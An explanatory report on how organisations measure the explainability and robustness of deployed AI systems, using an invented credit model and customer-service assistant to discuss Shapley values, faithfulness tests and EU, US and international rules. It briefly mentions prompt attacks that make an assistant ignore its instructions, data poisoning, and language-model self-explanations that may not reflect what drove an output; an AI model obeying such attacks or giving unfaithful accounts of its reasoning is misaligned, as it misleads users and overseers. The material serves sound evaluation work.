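# Measuring the explainability and robustness of deployed AI systems

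## Explainability, robustness and what makes a measurement good

Organisations increasingly have to demonstrate the explainability and robustness of the AI systems they run. Explainability is the degree to which an organisation can give a particular person the reasons for a system's output, in a form that person can use. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps performing acceptably under a stated range of changes to its inputs or surroundings. Both are properties of the deployed system, meaning the model in real use together with its data feeds, software and users. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the one that uses it, though the legal definitions are more detailed.

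An organisation cannot observe a system's explainability or robustness directly, so it has to choose a metric, which is a defined procedure for turning observations of the system into a number or a grade. It then has to argue that the metric captures what the organisation cares about, and this is much of the difficulty.

### Two example systems

Two invented systems show how much the starting position matters. The first is a consumer-credit model that a bank built itself. It estimates an applicant's probability of default from thirty facts about them, and the bank refuses applicants who score above a cut-off. The bank has the trained model, the training data and a log of every score, but feedback is slow. A borrower who will eventually default may pay on time for months, so the bank learns whether a score was any good only after a year or more, and it never learns this for the applicants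 it refused.

The second is a customer-service assistant that a firm built on a vendor's language model. The firm writes the instructions, supplies its help pages and sends each customer's message through the vendor's programming interface, which returns text. Staff can tell within minutes whether an answer about refunds was correct. But they cannot look inside the model, and the vendor updates it from time to time, so a test result from March may come from a version no longer in use in June.

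People call both the assistant and the credit model "black boxes", but for different reasons. A draft specification from ISO/IEC, two international standards bodies, distinguishes a closed box, from which outsiders can obtain only outputs, from an opaque box, whose workings are unintelligible even to someone with access to them. The assistant is both closed and opaque to the firm. The bank has access to the credit model's workings, but the model may still be opaque if it combines hundreds of decision trees.

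### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

The published version of that specification, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), defines explainability by whether "a given human audience" can comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The audience matters because a table of coefficients may explain a refusal to the bank's model reviewers but not to the applicant.

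A model is interpretable, in the sense used here, if it is simple enough for a person to read directly. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives the example of a sparse decision tree, a short series of questions that leads from the input to the answer. Transparency concerns the system as a whole: its purpose, the data that went into it, its performance and its limits. A bank could publish all of this and still be unable to explain the model's decision to an applicant who was refused.

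Terms such as explainability and interpretability have no settled definitions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, ties transparency to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability to "why", including what the output means to the user. This definition of interpretability has little to do with whether people can read the model. But in 10 of the 15 interviews in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), practitioners agreed that interpretability means understanding the model itself. A buyer should therefore ask what a vendor means by "interpretable".

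### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature, such as income or existing debt, a number for its contribution to one output. The best-known method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* applies the rule to a model that predicts apartment prices. The average prediction is €310,000, and the model predicts €300,000 for one apartment. Shapley values divide the difference of minus €10,000 among four features: a nearby park, an area of 50 square metres, a second-floor location and a ban on cats.

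The Shapley method adds the four facts about the apartment one at a time, in random order. After each addition, the model makes a prediction from the facts added so far, with values for the missing ones taken from another apartment picked at random from the data. Suppose the park and the floor area have been added and the prediction is €320,000. If adding the cat ban lowers it to €310,000, the ban contributed minus €10,000 for this order and this randomly picked apartment. The Shapley value of the ban is the average of such changes over all the orders and many randomly picked apartments. In the chapter's example, the Shapley values are plus €30,000 for the park, plus €10,000 for the area, zero for the floor it is on and minus €50,000 for the ban. They add up exactly to the gap between this apartment's prediction and the average prediction, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

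Shapley values are easy to misread, partly because they depend on the data that supply the borrowed values. The same chapter explains a model's estimate of a penguin's sex. Bill length mattered most when the penguin was compared with all penguins in the data, but body weight mattered most when it was compared with its own species. Similarly, a bank may get different reasons for refusing an applicant if it compares her with all applicants rather than only accepted ones. Borrowing values can also create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history. A positive value for a feature does not mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction, so Shapley values are a poor basis for advice. It is impractical for the bank to compute them exactly by going through every combination, because each of its thirty features can be combined with about 537 million possible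 sets of the others. Software therefore usually samples or takes shortcuts.

Other attribution methods make other choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they recommend reporting the assumptions next to the numbers. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order.)

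A counterfactual explanation is more direct for someone who wants to know what to do next, because it states a change to the input that would have changed the result. In the refused-loan example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the applicant earned £30,000 and would have received the loan at £45,000. The method looks for the smallest change that leads to the desired outcome, which can be stated without describing the model's internal logic. But several such changes usually exist, and the applicant may be unable to make the one calculated to be smallest. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that the useful counterfactual is the change the applicant would find easiest. The bank rarely knows which change that is, and the answer can shift once the applicant starts trying. The paper prefers models that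 people can read directly.

Example-based explanations present similar cases. A loan officer might see five past borrowers with similar figures and how their loans turned out. This suits people who already reason from precedent, but its usefulness depends on how similarity is defined.

A language model can also explain its own output. If a customer asks the assistant why it refused a refund, it will produce fluent reasons, but researchers disagree about how faithful such explanations are, meaning how accurately they represent what the model does for a particular input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls their faithfulness questionable and notes that the same input can produce a different output and a different explanation on the next run. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, raising their accuracy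 by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

An explanation may help an outsider predict a model's behavior even if it doesn't describe the model's internal process. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what actually affected a decision, from a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not they played any part in it. A customer who reads the assistant's reasons cannot tell whether they are a rationale or a justification.

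### Robustness to what?

A claim that a system is robust is incomplete unless it specifies which changes the system can withstand. NIST defines robustness broadly, as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", and extends the goal to uses that nobody anticipated. That is a sensible aim for designers, but testers need a narrower definition. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as keeping performance within an acceptable tolerance under specified changes to the input. The bank's model might cope well with small errors in stated income but badly with a recession, and calling it "robust" without specifying the change would hide that weakness.

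The data a deployed system receives can change without anyone intending harm, such as when customers adopt new slang, a data supplier changes a format, or unemployment rises. A difference between the data a system was developed on and the data it receives in use is a distribution shift, called drift if it builds up over time. Other changes are attacks, such as when an applicant alters whichever figures affect the score most, or a customer words a message so that the assistant ignores its instructions. Testers study both kinds of change with perturbations, which are controlled changes to an input, but they summarize the results differently. For natural change, the average result over likely conditions is often informative. An attacker looks for the worst case and tries again after failing, so an assistant that resists 99% of hostile messages may still fail against someone with a few hundred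 attempts. Metrics for attacks therefore state a limit on the attacker. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system still handles correctly when an attacker may change them within a stated limit. Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of the attacker's goals, that succeed within a stated number of attempts.

### From a property to a decision

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) borrows from the social sciences an account of how measurement should proceed. It starts with a broad background concept, on which people hold various views, moves to an explicit definition, then to an instrument, and only then to measurements. An organisation needs two further steps, a threshold and a decision that depends on it. With invented figures, the chain for the two systems could look like this:

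| Step | Credit model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Ranks applicants by risk even in a weak economy | Answers refund questions correctly however customers phrase them |
| Metric | Share of pairs, one defaulter and one repayer, in which the defaulter has the higher risk score, on loans from the last downturn | Share of 500 reworded questions that the assistant answers correctly |
| Threshold | At most 3 percentage points below a normal year | At least 97% |
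| Decision | Keep the model, or send borderline cases to staff | Accept the vendor's update, or route refund questions to people |

The 3 points and the 97% depend on how much harm an error does and what the alternative is, and cannot be derived mathematically. NIST therefore leaves both metrics and thresholds to human judgment. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the playbook for the same framework, advises organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document whatever they will not or cannot measure.

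### Validity, reliability and cost

Validity is whether a metric captures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that, strictly, validity belongs to an interpretation and use of scores rather than to the test itself. The 500 questions may be a fair check on refund answers but worthless as evidence that the assistant is "safe". The paper names two major threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the property, as when every test question is in tidy English and half the customers write in something else. Scores can also reflect something irrelevant, as when reviewers give longer explanations higher marks.

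*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several checks for a measurement, including whether it looks plausible, covers all relevant aspects of the property, agrees with other measurements of the same property, and predicts related things that one can observe. The last check is the hardest to pass by luck. For example, the bank's drift metric fails it if the metric rises and defaults never follow.

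A metric's formula can make its scores misleading. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, studied fairness metrics for recommender systems and found that many had an unknown range or extremes that no input could reach. In their example, a metric nominally runs from 0 (fairest) to 1 but can only take values from 0.3 to 0.6, so a score of 0.5 looks middling but is towards the bad end. This evidence comes from fairness metrics, but anyone offered an explainability score can also ask what the best and worst possible systems would score.

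A metric is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement under the same conditions. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people work with, covers whether results hold over time, across versions of the evaluation and between different raters. (NIST's phrase "valid and reliable" AI describes the system, not the metric.) A metric can be reliable but invalid, like a bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high. It can also be valid but unreliable, which is a common problem with the assistant because its answers vary from run to run. If its score moves between 95% and 98% on an unchanged model, a drop of two points after an update is very weak evidence that the update made it worse.

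Metrics differ in the resources they require. Some need thousands of extra runs of the model. Others need labelled data, which the bank gets a year late and the firm has to pay staff to produce. Others need access to the model's internals, which the vendor may refuse to sell. Studies with real users take people's time, and Rampisela and colleagues note that computed metrics are popular largely because they avoid this. Tools also need upkeep, which is easy to forget. Of the 28 open-source robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues found, five were still active in January 2026, and the median project became inactive after about three years and five months. An organisation that relies on such a tool for its evidence may end up maintaining it.

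### What there is to check against

Ground truth is the correct answer against which a tester could check an output or an explanation. It often exists for outputs, though imperfectly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) notes that a label need not match the real-world value. For example, the bank may record a default after ninety days of missed payments by a borrower who later repays in full. Still, a tester can change the inputs, compare the new outputs with known answers and count the errors. The weakness of robustness testing is that it covers only the inputs testers think to try. A firm that tests misspellings and angry customers, but not a customer who pastes in a forty-message email thread, won't learn how the system handles that thread.

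There is usually no known correct answer to check an explanation against. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two possible meanings of a correct answer. It could be the features that cause the outcome in the world, or the features that drive the model's prediction, even if they make no sense. If the credit model relies on a meaningless quirk in the data, a faithful explanation has to show the quirk. Finding out what drives the model is hard. A tester can try removing a feature to see how the output changes, but a credit application needs some value for income, and any value the tester substitutes may create an applicant unlike any the model was trained on.

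Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoided this problem by building artificial datasets from which they could remove parts cleanly, and tested nine explanation methods on them. None matched the known answer consistently across images, time series and tables. On a table with three features, a simple gradient method scored 0.98 on a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, while KernelSHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values, scored 0.60. The best method on time series scored 0.52. Part of the shortfall may come from differing definitions, since their framework defines the true importance of a part as the change in output when that part alone is removed, whereas Shapley values average over many combinations. Even an artificial ground truth therefore depends on a choice about what "contribution" means. The choice is wider for language models, because several explanations may all be valid for open-ended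 tasks such as dialogue, as *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) points out.

### Numbers and judgment

An organisation can use quantitative measures to establish how often something happens, how large an effect is and whether a new version is worse than the old one, and it needs them to set a threshold. However, it cannot tell from these measures whether it is counting the wrong thing.

Qualitative measures are better at finding unexpected failures and the reasons behind them. In an expert review, a senior credit officer might read fifty refusals with their explanations and mark every reason that makes no sense in lending. Interviews can show how applicants understood a refusal letter. In a structured walk-through, reviewers follow one case from input to final decision with a fixed set of questions, and stop wherever nobody can explain what happened. These methods involve few people, so they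 provide little evidence of how often a failure occurs. Their results also depend on who those people are, and two reviewers may disagree about the same case.

Measures that involve people can also be quantitative, such as an experiment that counts how many loan officers catch a faulty score. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) argues that researchers make too little use of human evaluation, and cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI in which only 5% explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in any depth. Qualitative and quantitative measures work best in sequence. If three of ten applicants in interviews read "short credit history" as a remark about their age, the bank has found a fault in its letters that no attribution score would have shown. It can then survey a thousand applicants to find out how common the misreading is.

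## What laws and standards require organisations to measure

Laws, supervisors' guidance and technical standards partly determine what an organisation measures. Most specify a property that a system must have, a few specify a metric, and very few set a threshold. The bank with the credit model has several overlapping duties to explain and test it, far more than the firm with the assistant has.

### The EU AI Act

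The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The bank built its credit model and uses it, so it has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Answering questions about refunds is not on the list, so for the assistant the Act mainly requires that customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

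The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amending law of 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them, partly because the standards meant to help providers comply were late. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An Annex III system already on the market by 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Banks retrain credit models regularly, so the bank will have to decide which retrainings count as substantial.

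Article 13 comes closest to a general explainability requirement. A provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and, where applicable, information that helps deployers explain the output. The article does not specify how to measure interpretability, or whether giving the bank's loan officers a table of feature attributions is better evidence than an experiment on whether they spot faulty scores. The experiment fits the wording more closely, because the wording concerns what deployers can do with the output.

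Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, concludes that a single evaluation before release cannot satisfy this requirement. The provider chooses the accuracy metrics and must declare them, with the accuracy levels, in the instructions for use. If the bank sold its credit model to smaller lenders, they could compare the declared figures with their own results. The Act sets no minimum figure and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

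The Act also defines robustness more narrowly than many researchers do. In Article 15, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A provider may achieve this with backup systems as well as with a better model. The article covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, so a bank that tests its model only against typing errors and recessions has not covered the whole article. The relevant paragraph, reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, lists tampering with training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

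Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it operates, following a written plan, and to check that the system still complies. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, but the article does not specify which metrics to use or how often to compute them. Because defaults take so long to appear, the bank's plan also needs earlier signals, such as a change in the incomes that applicants report.

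Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of almost any Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation even if another company built the model. The Act sets no metric for "clear and meaningful", but a list of Shapley values alone would probably not meet that standard for most applicants.

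This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and for automated credit decisions it often does. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a mobile operator that had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that sending a complex formula alone would not be enough. It said it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

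### European standards

Providers can deal with vague requirements like these by following a harmonised standard, a European standard requested by the European Commission. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since authorities must then disprove conformity. It has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Explainability is not a separate area, so requirements for explanations will probably have to fit under transparency or human oversight.

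The two bodies have delivered little so far. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. As of the timeline's October 2026 update, only one harmonised standard for the Act existed, EN 18286 on quality management. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026 through the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the reference to the standard on 19 October, as the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

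CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, which covers how a provider organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Following the standard helps a bank show that it is well organised, but creates no presumption that its model is robust enough or that loan officers can interpret the output.

The standards that would help with those questions belong to a draft series called prEN 18229. Part 2 covers transparency and Part 4 covers accuracy, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* and a companion page. Part 5 covers robustness. The project page from DIN, the German standards body, titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the robustness part, and DIN's page for accuracy gives the same date. The committee may have split an older project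 on that day, but neither page lists a draft. Work on human oversight and cybersecurity is further along. The human oversight draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN, and the comment period for the cybersecurity draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), ran from May to July.

Searching for these drafts by title is more reliable than searching by part number, because the part numbers changed during 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists Part 2 as transparency, but an older Portail Qualité sheet lists it as accuracy and robustness. In March, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), listed transparency and human oversight together as Part 3. DIN's page for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary about transparency.

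CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut in which the bodies skip the final vote if the public comment stage ends positively, and deal with the comments in the next version. The first edition of a standard may therefore contain faults that experts have already pointed out. The drafting process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, called for more openness.

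### International standards

ISO and IEC are further along, but following their standards does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Their explainability document, ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, is a technical specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. It describes methods for different audiences and purposes, and leaves organisations to decide how explainable a system must be.

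The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, an overview, came out in 2021, and Part 2, on formal methods (which use mathematical proof), came out in 2023 (Portail Qualité, *Trustworthy AI*, 2024). Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025. That draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) is the most detailed of these texts on how to set a threshold.

Under the draft, an organisation specifies before development which changes the network should withstand, including their type, variability and intensity. It sets thresholds and justifies them in writing. If it sets none then, it must set them during development, using the network's baseline performance. It then tests each change separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations, because a network that withstands noise and poor lighting separately may still fail when both occur. If the network moves to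 different hardware, which can alter the precision of its arithmetic, the organisation should check the thresholds again. Once the network is in use, the organisation regularly collects data representative of that use and tests the network against the same thresholds, and does this more often if the risks are high.

The draft also distinguishes between changes inside and outside the conditions the system was designed for. In its example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany, background noise falls inside and Austrian German outside. Users can learn from a test on Austrian speakers what to expect in Austria, although the test does not extend the recogniser's intended use to that country. Overall performance may also change when each recording is familiar but the mix differs from what the developers assumed, for example if they expected equal numbers of men and women and 80%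 of the speakers are men.

The series applies only to neural networks. If the bank's model consists of decision trees, the standard does not cover it, but the bank can borrow the procedure. The assistant runs on a neural network, but the firm took no part when the vendor specified and developed it. The firm can still carry out the later steps by setting its own threshold for refund questions and repeating the test on recent customer messages.

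### The United States and Singapore

The most specific American duty to explain concerns credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days, that either states its reasons or offers to provide them on request. The lender must give its specific, principal reasons and cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually relied on, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness.

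The commentary even describes how to find the principal reasons in a points-based scoring system. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average points of applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. Alternatively, it can compare them with the average of all applicants. Suppose, with invented figures, that an applicant has 10 points for existing debt and 20 for income:

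| Factor | Applicant | Average just above cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 10 | 40 | 30 | 22 | 12 |
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 34 | 14 |

One method gives debt as the first reason and the other gives income. The commentary accepts both methods, and any other that produces substantially similar results. This flexibility matters to the bank because a model made of hundreds of decision trees has no separate points for each factor. The bank would have to derive its reasons from something like Shapley values, and then test whether they match what the model does.

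US bank supervisors issued guidance in 2011 on model risk, the harm that can follow from a wrong or misused model, and revised it in April 2026. Under the guidance, people who did not build the model check whether its design is sound, compare its predictions with what happened, and watch for deterioration in use. These checks concern robustness more than explainability, though it is hard to judge a design that nobody can explain. Banks choose their own metrics and tolerances. The revised version excludes generative AI, so a bank would find little in it about testing a generative AI assistant.

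NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and applies to any sector. Its Measure function, one of four, covers both explainability and robustness. Under it, organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results hold beyond the conditions in which they developed it. They should also evaluate its security and resilience, explain and validate the model, and interpret its output in context. They should monitor the system in production and involve assessors who were not its front-line developers. Finally, they should evaluate whether their metrics work, a step that few of the other texts include.

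Singapore is more specific about methods. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority developed AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with free software. For explainability, the software computes Shapley values. For robustness, it compares a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered. The framework sets no pass mark. The bank could run both tests on its credit model. The robustness test would measure how well the model withstands one attack, but the explainability test would only produce explanations, without assessing their quality. For applications built on language models, such as the assistant, AI Verify has a separate tool called Project Moonshot, which runs benchmarks and hostile prompts.

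### Criteria for a legally useful metric

Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, asked what a metric would need in order to serve the AI Act. They worked from the Commission's 2021 draft and found two purposes for explanations in it. Users of a system, now called deployers, had to be able to interpret its output and act on it properly, and providers had to be able to show that they complied. The paper derives four criteria from these purposes:

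- Risk-focused: the metric should show how far the explanations help people assess risks to the rights and freedoms of those affected.
- Model-agnostic: it should work for every kind of AI system the Act covers.
- Goal-aware: it should adapt to the needs of different audiences and to all the high-risk uses.
- Intelligible and accessible: others should be able to find out how the metric works and reproduce its results, without trade secrets or subjective judgments in the way.

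Few metrics could satisfy all four, because the last two conflict. Testing an explanation on loan officers is the most direct way to learn whether it helps them, but people's judgments vary, so the results are harder to reproduce. A computed score is easy to reproduce but may be only weakly related to what the officers understood.

Sovrano and colleagues also treat truthfulness as a separate property because, they argue, an explanation can be wrong and still be of high quality, as has often happened in science. A lender cannot rely on this distinction, though it may be reasonable in philosophy, because Regulation B requires lenders to give the reasons that actually counted in a decision. A bank that adopted such an explainability metric would need a separate measure of faithfulness.

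Some of the legal reasoning is also out of date, because the draft had no equivalent of Article 86. The audiences the paper names are mainly providers, users and standards bodies. A goal-aware metric would now also have to work for refused applicants, who are probably the hardest audience to satisfy.

### What the texts leave to the organisation

| Text | What it requires or recommends | Metric | Threshold |
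|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Output that deployers can interpret | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Provider declares its own accuracy metrics | "Appropriate" level |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring of performance in use | None | None of its own |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation for the person affected | None | "Clear and meaningful" |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Explainability | Describes methods | None |
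| ISO/IEC 24029-3, draft | Robustness of neural networks | Several statistical measures | Organisation sets and justifies it |
| Regulation B | Specific, principal reasons for a refusal | Two ways to rank the reasons | None; commentary suggests at most four reasons |
| US model-risk guidance | Sound design, checked predictions | None | Bank sets its own |
| NIST framework | Both properties | None | None |
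| AI Verify | Both properties | Shapley values; accuracy under attack | None |

An organisation therefore has to supply most of the right-hand column itself. Legislators have good reason to leave this to organisations, because they cannot know what fall in accuracy is tolerable in both a credit model and a medical device, and a fixed number would soon be out of date. But an organisation can then pick a metric on which its system happens to do well. An authority can object that the level is not "appropriate", but it will have no agreed figure to cite until the standards on accuracy and robustness exist.

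In the meantime, organisations depend heavily on their written justification. EU AI Regulation Decoded suggests that each piece of evidence state the system and version, the date, who ran the test, the method and the findings. It should also record the organisation's response to the findings, the named person who accepts the remaining risk, and the date of the next review. The bank can record all of this for its credit model, and should add its reasons for the metric and threshold it chose before seeing the results.

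The firm with the assistant may be unable to fill in even the version. The Act requires the vendor to document its model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. But the European Parliament notes that, by October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for such general-purpose models. The Commission instead refers providers to a voluntary code of practice. None of this establishes whether the assistant answers refund questions correctly, so the firm will have to test that itself. It will also have to negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before changing the model.

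## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The bank can compute Shapley values for every applicant it refuses. But a US lender must give the actual reasons for a refusal, and the largest Shapley values may not identify them. The bank therefore needs a test of faithfulness, and many exist. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that introduced or used computed measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

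Most faithfulness tests assume that if a feature mattered to a score, changing the feature should change the score. A tester alters the input, runs the model again and checks whether the score changed as the explanation implied. This approach is attractive because it requires no ground truth for the explanation. But testers can alter an input in many ways, and their choice often determines which explanation does best.

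### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Suppose, with invented figures, that three features count against an applicant. A and B record the same debt, A from her application form and B from a credit bureau. C is a separate matter, such as a recent missed payment. A tester removes a feature by replacing her value with that of an unremarkable applicant. The model then gives these scores for refusal:

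| Features kept | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A, B or both | 0.80 |
| C | 0.40 |
| C together with A, B or both | 0.95 |

Sufficiency measures how much of the score survives when the tester keeps only the features that the explanation selected. If s(x) is the score on the full application and R is the set of selected features,

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone), and lower is better.

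An explanation that names A scores 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, and one that names C scores 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. Lower scores are better on this test, so the explanation that names A is better.

Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the tester takes the selected features away:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), and higher is better.

Removing A leaves the score at 0.95 because B still records the debt, so A gets 0. Removing C lowers the score to 0.80, so C gets 0.15 and is now the better explanation.

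Both results are correct. The debt alone produces nearly the full score, but the model doesn't need A when it has B. Shapley values fall in between because they average over every order of adding the features. They are 0.325 each for A and B, and 0.20 for C. The debt has a larger total than C, but the Shapley method splits it between A and B. If several features recorded the same debt, each could get a smaller value than C.

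In this case the bank can remove the conflict by treating A and B as a single feature, "debt". Debt then does better than C on both sufficiency (0.15 against 0.55) and comprehensiveness (0.55 against 0.15). But the bank has to recompute the Shapley values for the group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a group's Shapley value does not in general equal the sum of its members' values. Here the group's value is 0.625, while the values of A and B add up to 0.65.

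### Deletion and insertion curves

To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the tester has to decide how many features to select. Deletion and insertion curves avoid this choice by using the whole ranking. To draw a deletion curve, the tester removes features one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the model's score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order. The score should rise early, so a larger area is better.

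Since A and B are interchangeable, the example has only three distinct rankings:

| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.625 | 0.708 |
| A, C, B | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| C, A, B | 0.708 | 0.625 |

The ranking A, C, B comes first on insertion but last on deletion, because the score stays high until both records of the debt are removed. Yet it is arguably the best ranking for a refusal letter with room for two reasons, since the letter would cite the debt and the missed payment rather than the debt twice.

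### Infidelity

The tests so far use only the selection or order of the features. Infidelity also uses the size of the attributions, by treating them as a prediction of how the score will change:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²], and lower is better.

Here I is a perturbation, φ is the list of attributions, and E is the average over many perturbations. φ·I is the change predicted from the attributions. When each feature is either kept or removed, φ·I is the sum of the removed features' attributions. The term in square brackets is the observed change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and observed changes.

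The Shapley values are one explanation of the refusal. Another comes from feature ablation, a simple method that removes each feature alone and measures how much the score falls. The score falls by 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.15 for C.

| Perturbations | Infidelity of Shapley values | Infidelity of feature ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 0.071 | 0 |
| Remove each possible combination equally often | 0.072 | 0.113 |

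If the tester removes one feature at a time, an explanation that gives the debt no importance gets a perfect result. If the tester also removes combinations of features, the Shapley values do better. Both rows use the same formula, so an infidelity figure means little unless the report also describes the perturbations used. The figure also depends on the scale of the model's scores and has no upper limit, which makes it hard to set a threshold.

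### Inputs the model has never met

Suppose a tester replaces the debt figure on the application form (A) with an ordinary one but keeps the large figure from the credit bureau (B). If the model was trained only on applications where the two figures agree, its output for this mismatch may be partly arbitrary. If the score falls, the tester can't tell whether the debt or the unusual combination of figures caused it.

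Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, describe the same problem in images, where testers black out the important pixels before giving the image to the model. They report that a standard removal metric sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the ground truth. Testers may not notice the problem because, as Manna and Sett (2024) observe in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, the usual removal metrics don't check whether the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

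The result also depends on what the tester puts in place of the removed feature. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and a standard image classifier, using replacements such as black, the average colour, blocks of noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed substantially with the replacement. A tester could therefore look for a replacement that favoured a particular method.

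Rankings on the insertion test were much steadier across 11 replacements, but because of a flaw in the test. It starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the model's training data. A method scored well if it quickly made the image resemble the training data again. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images closer to the training data.

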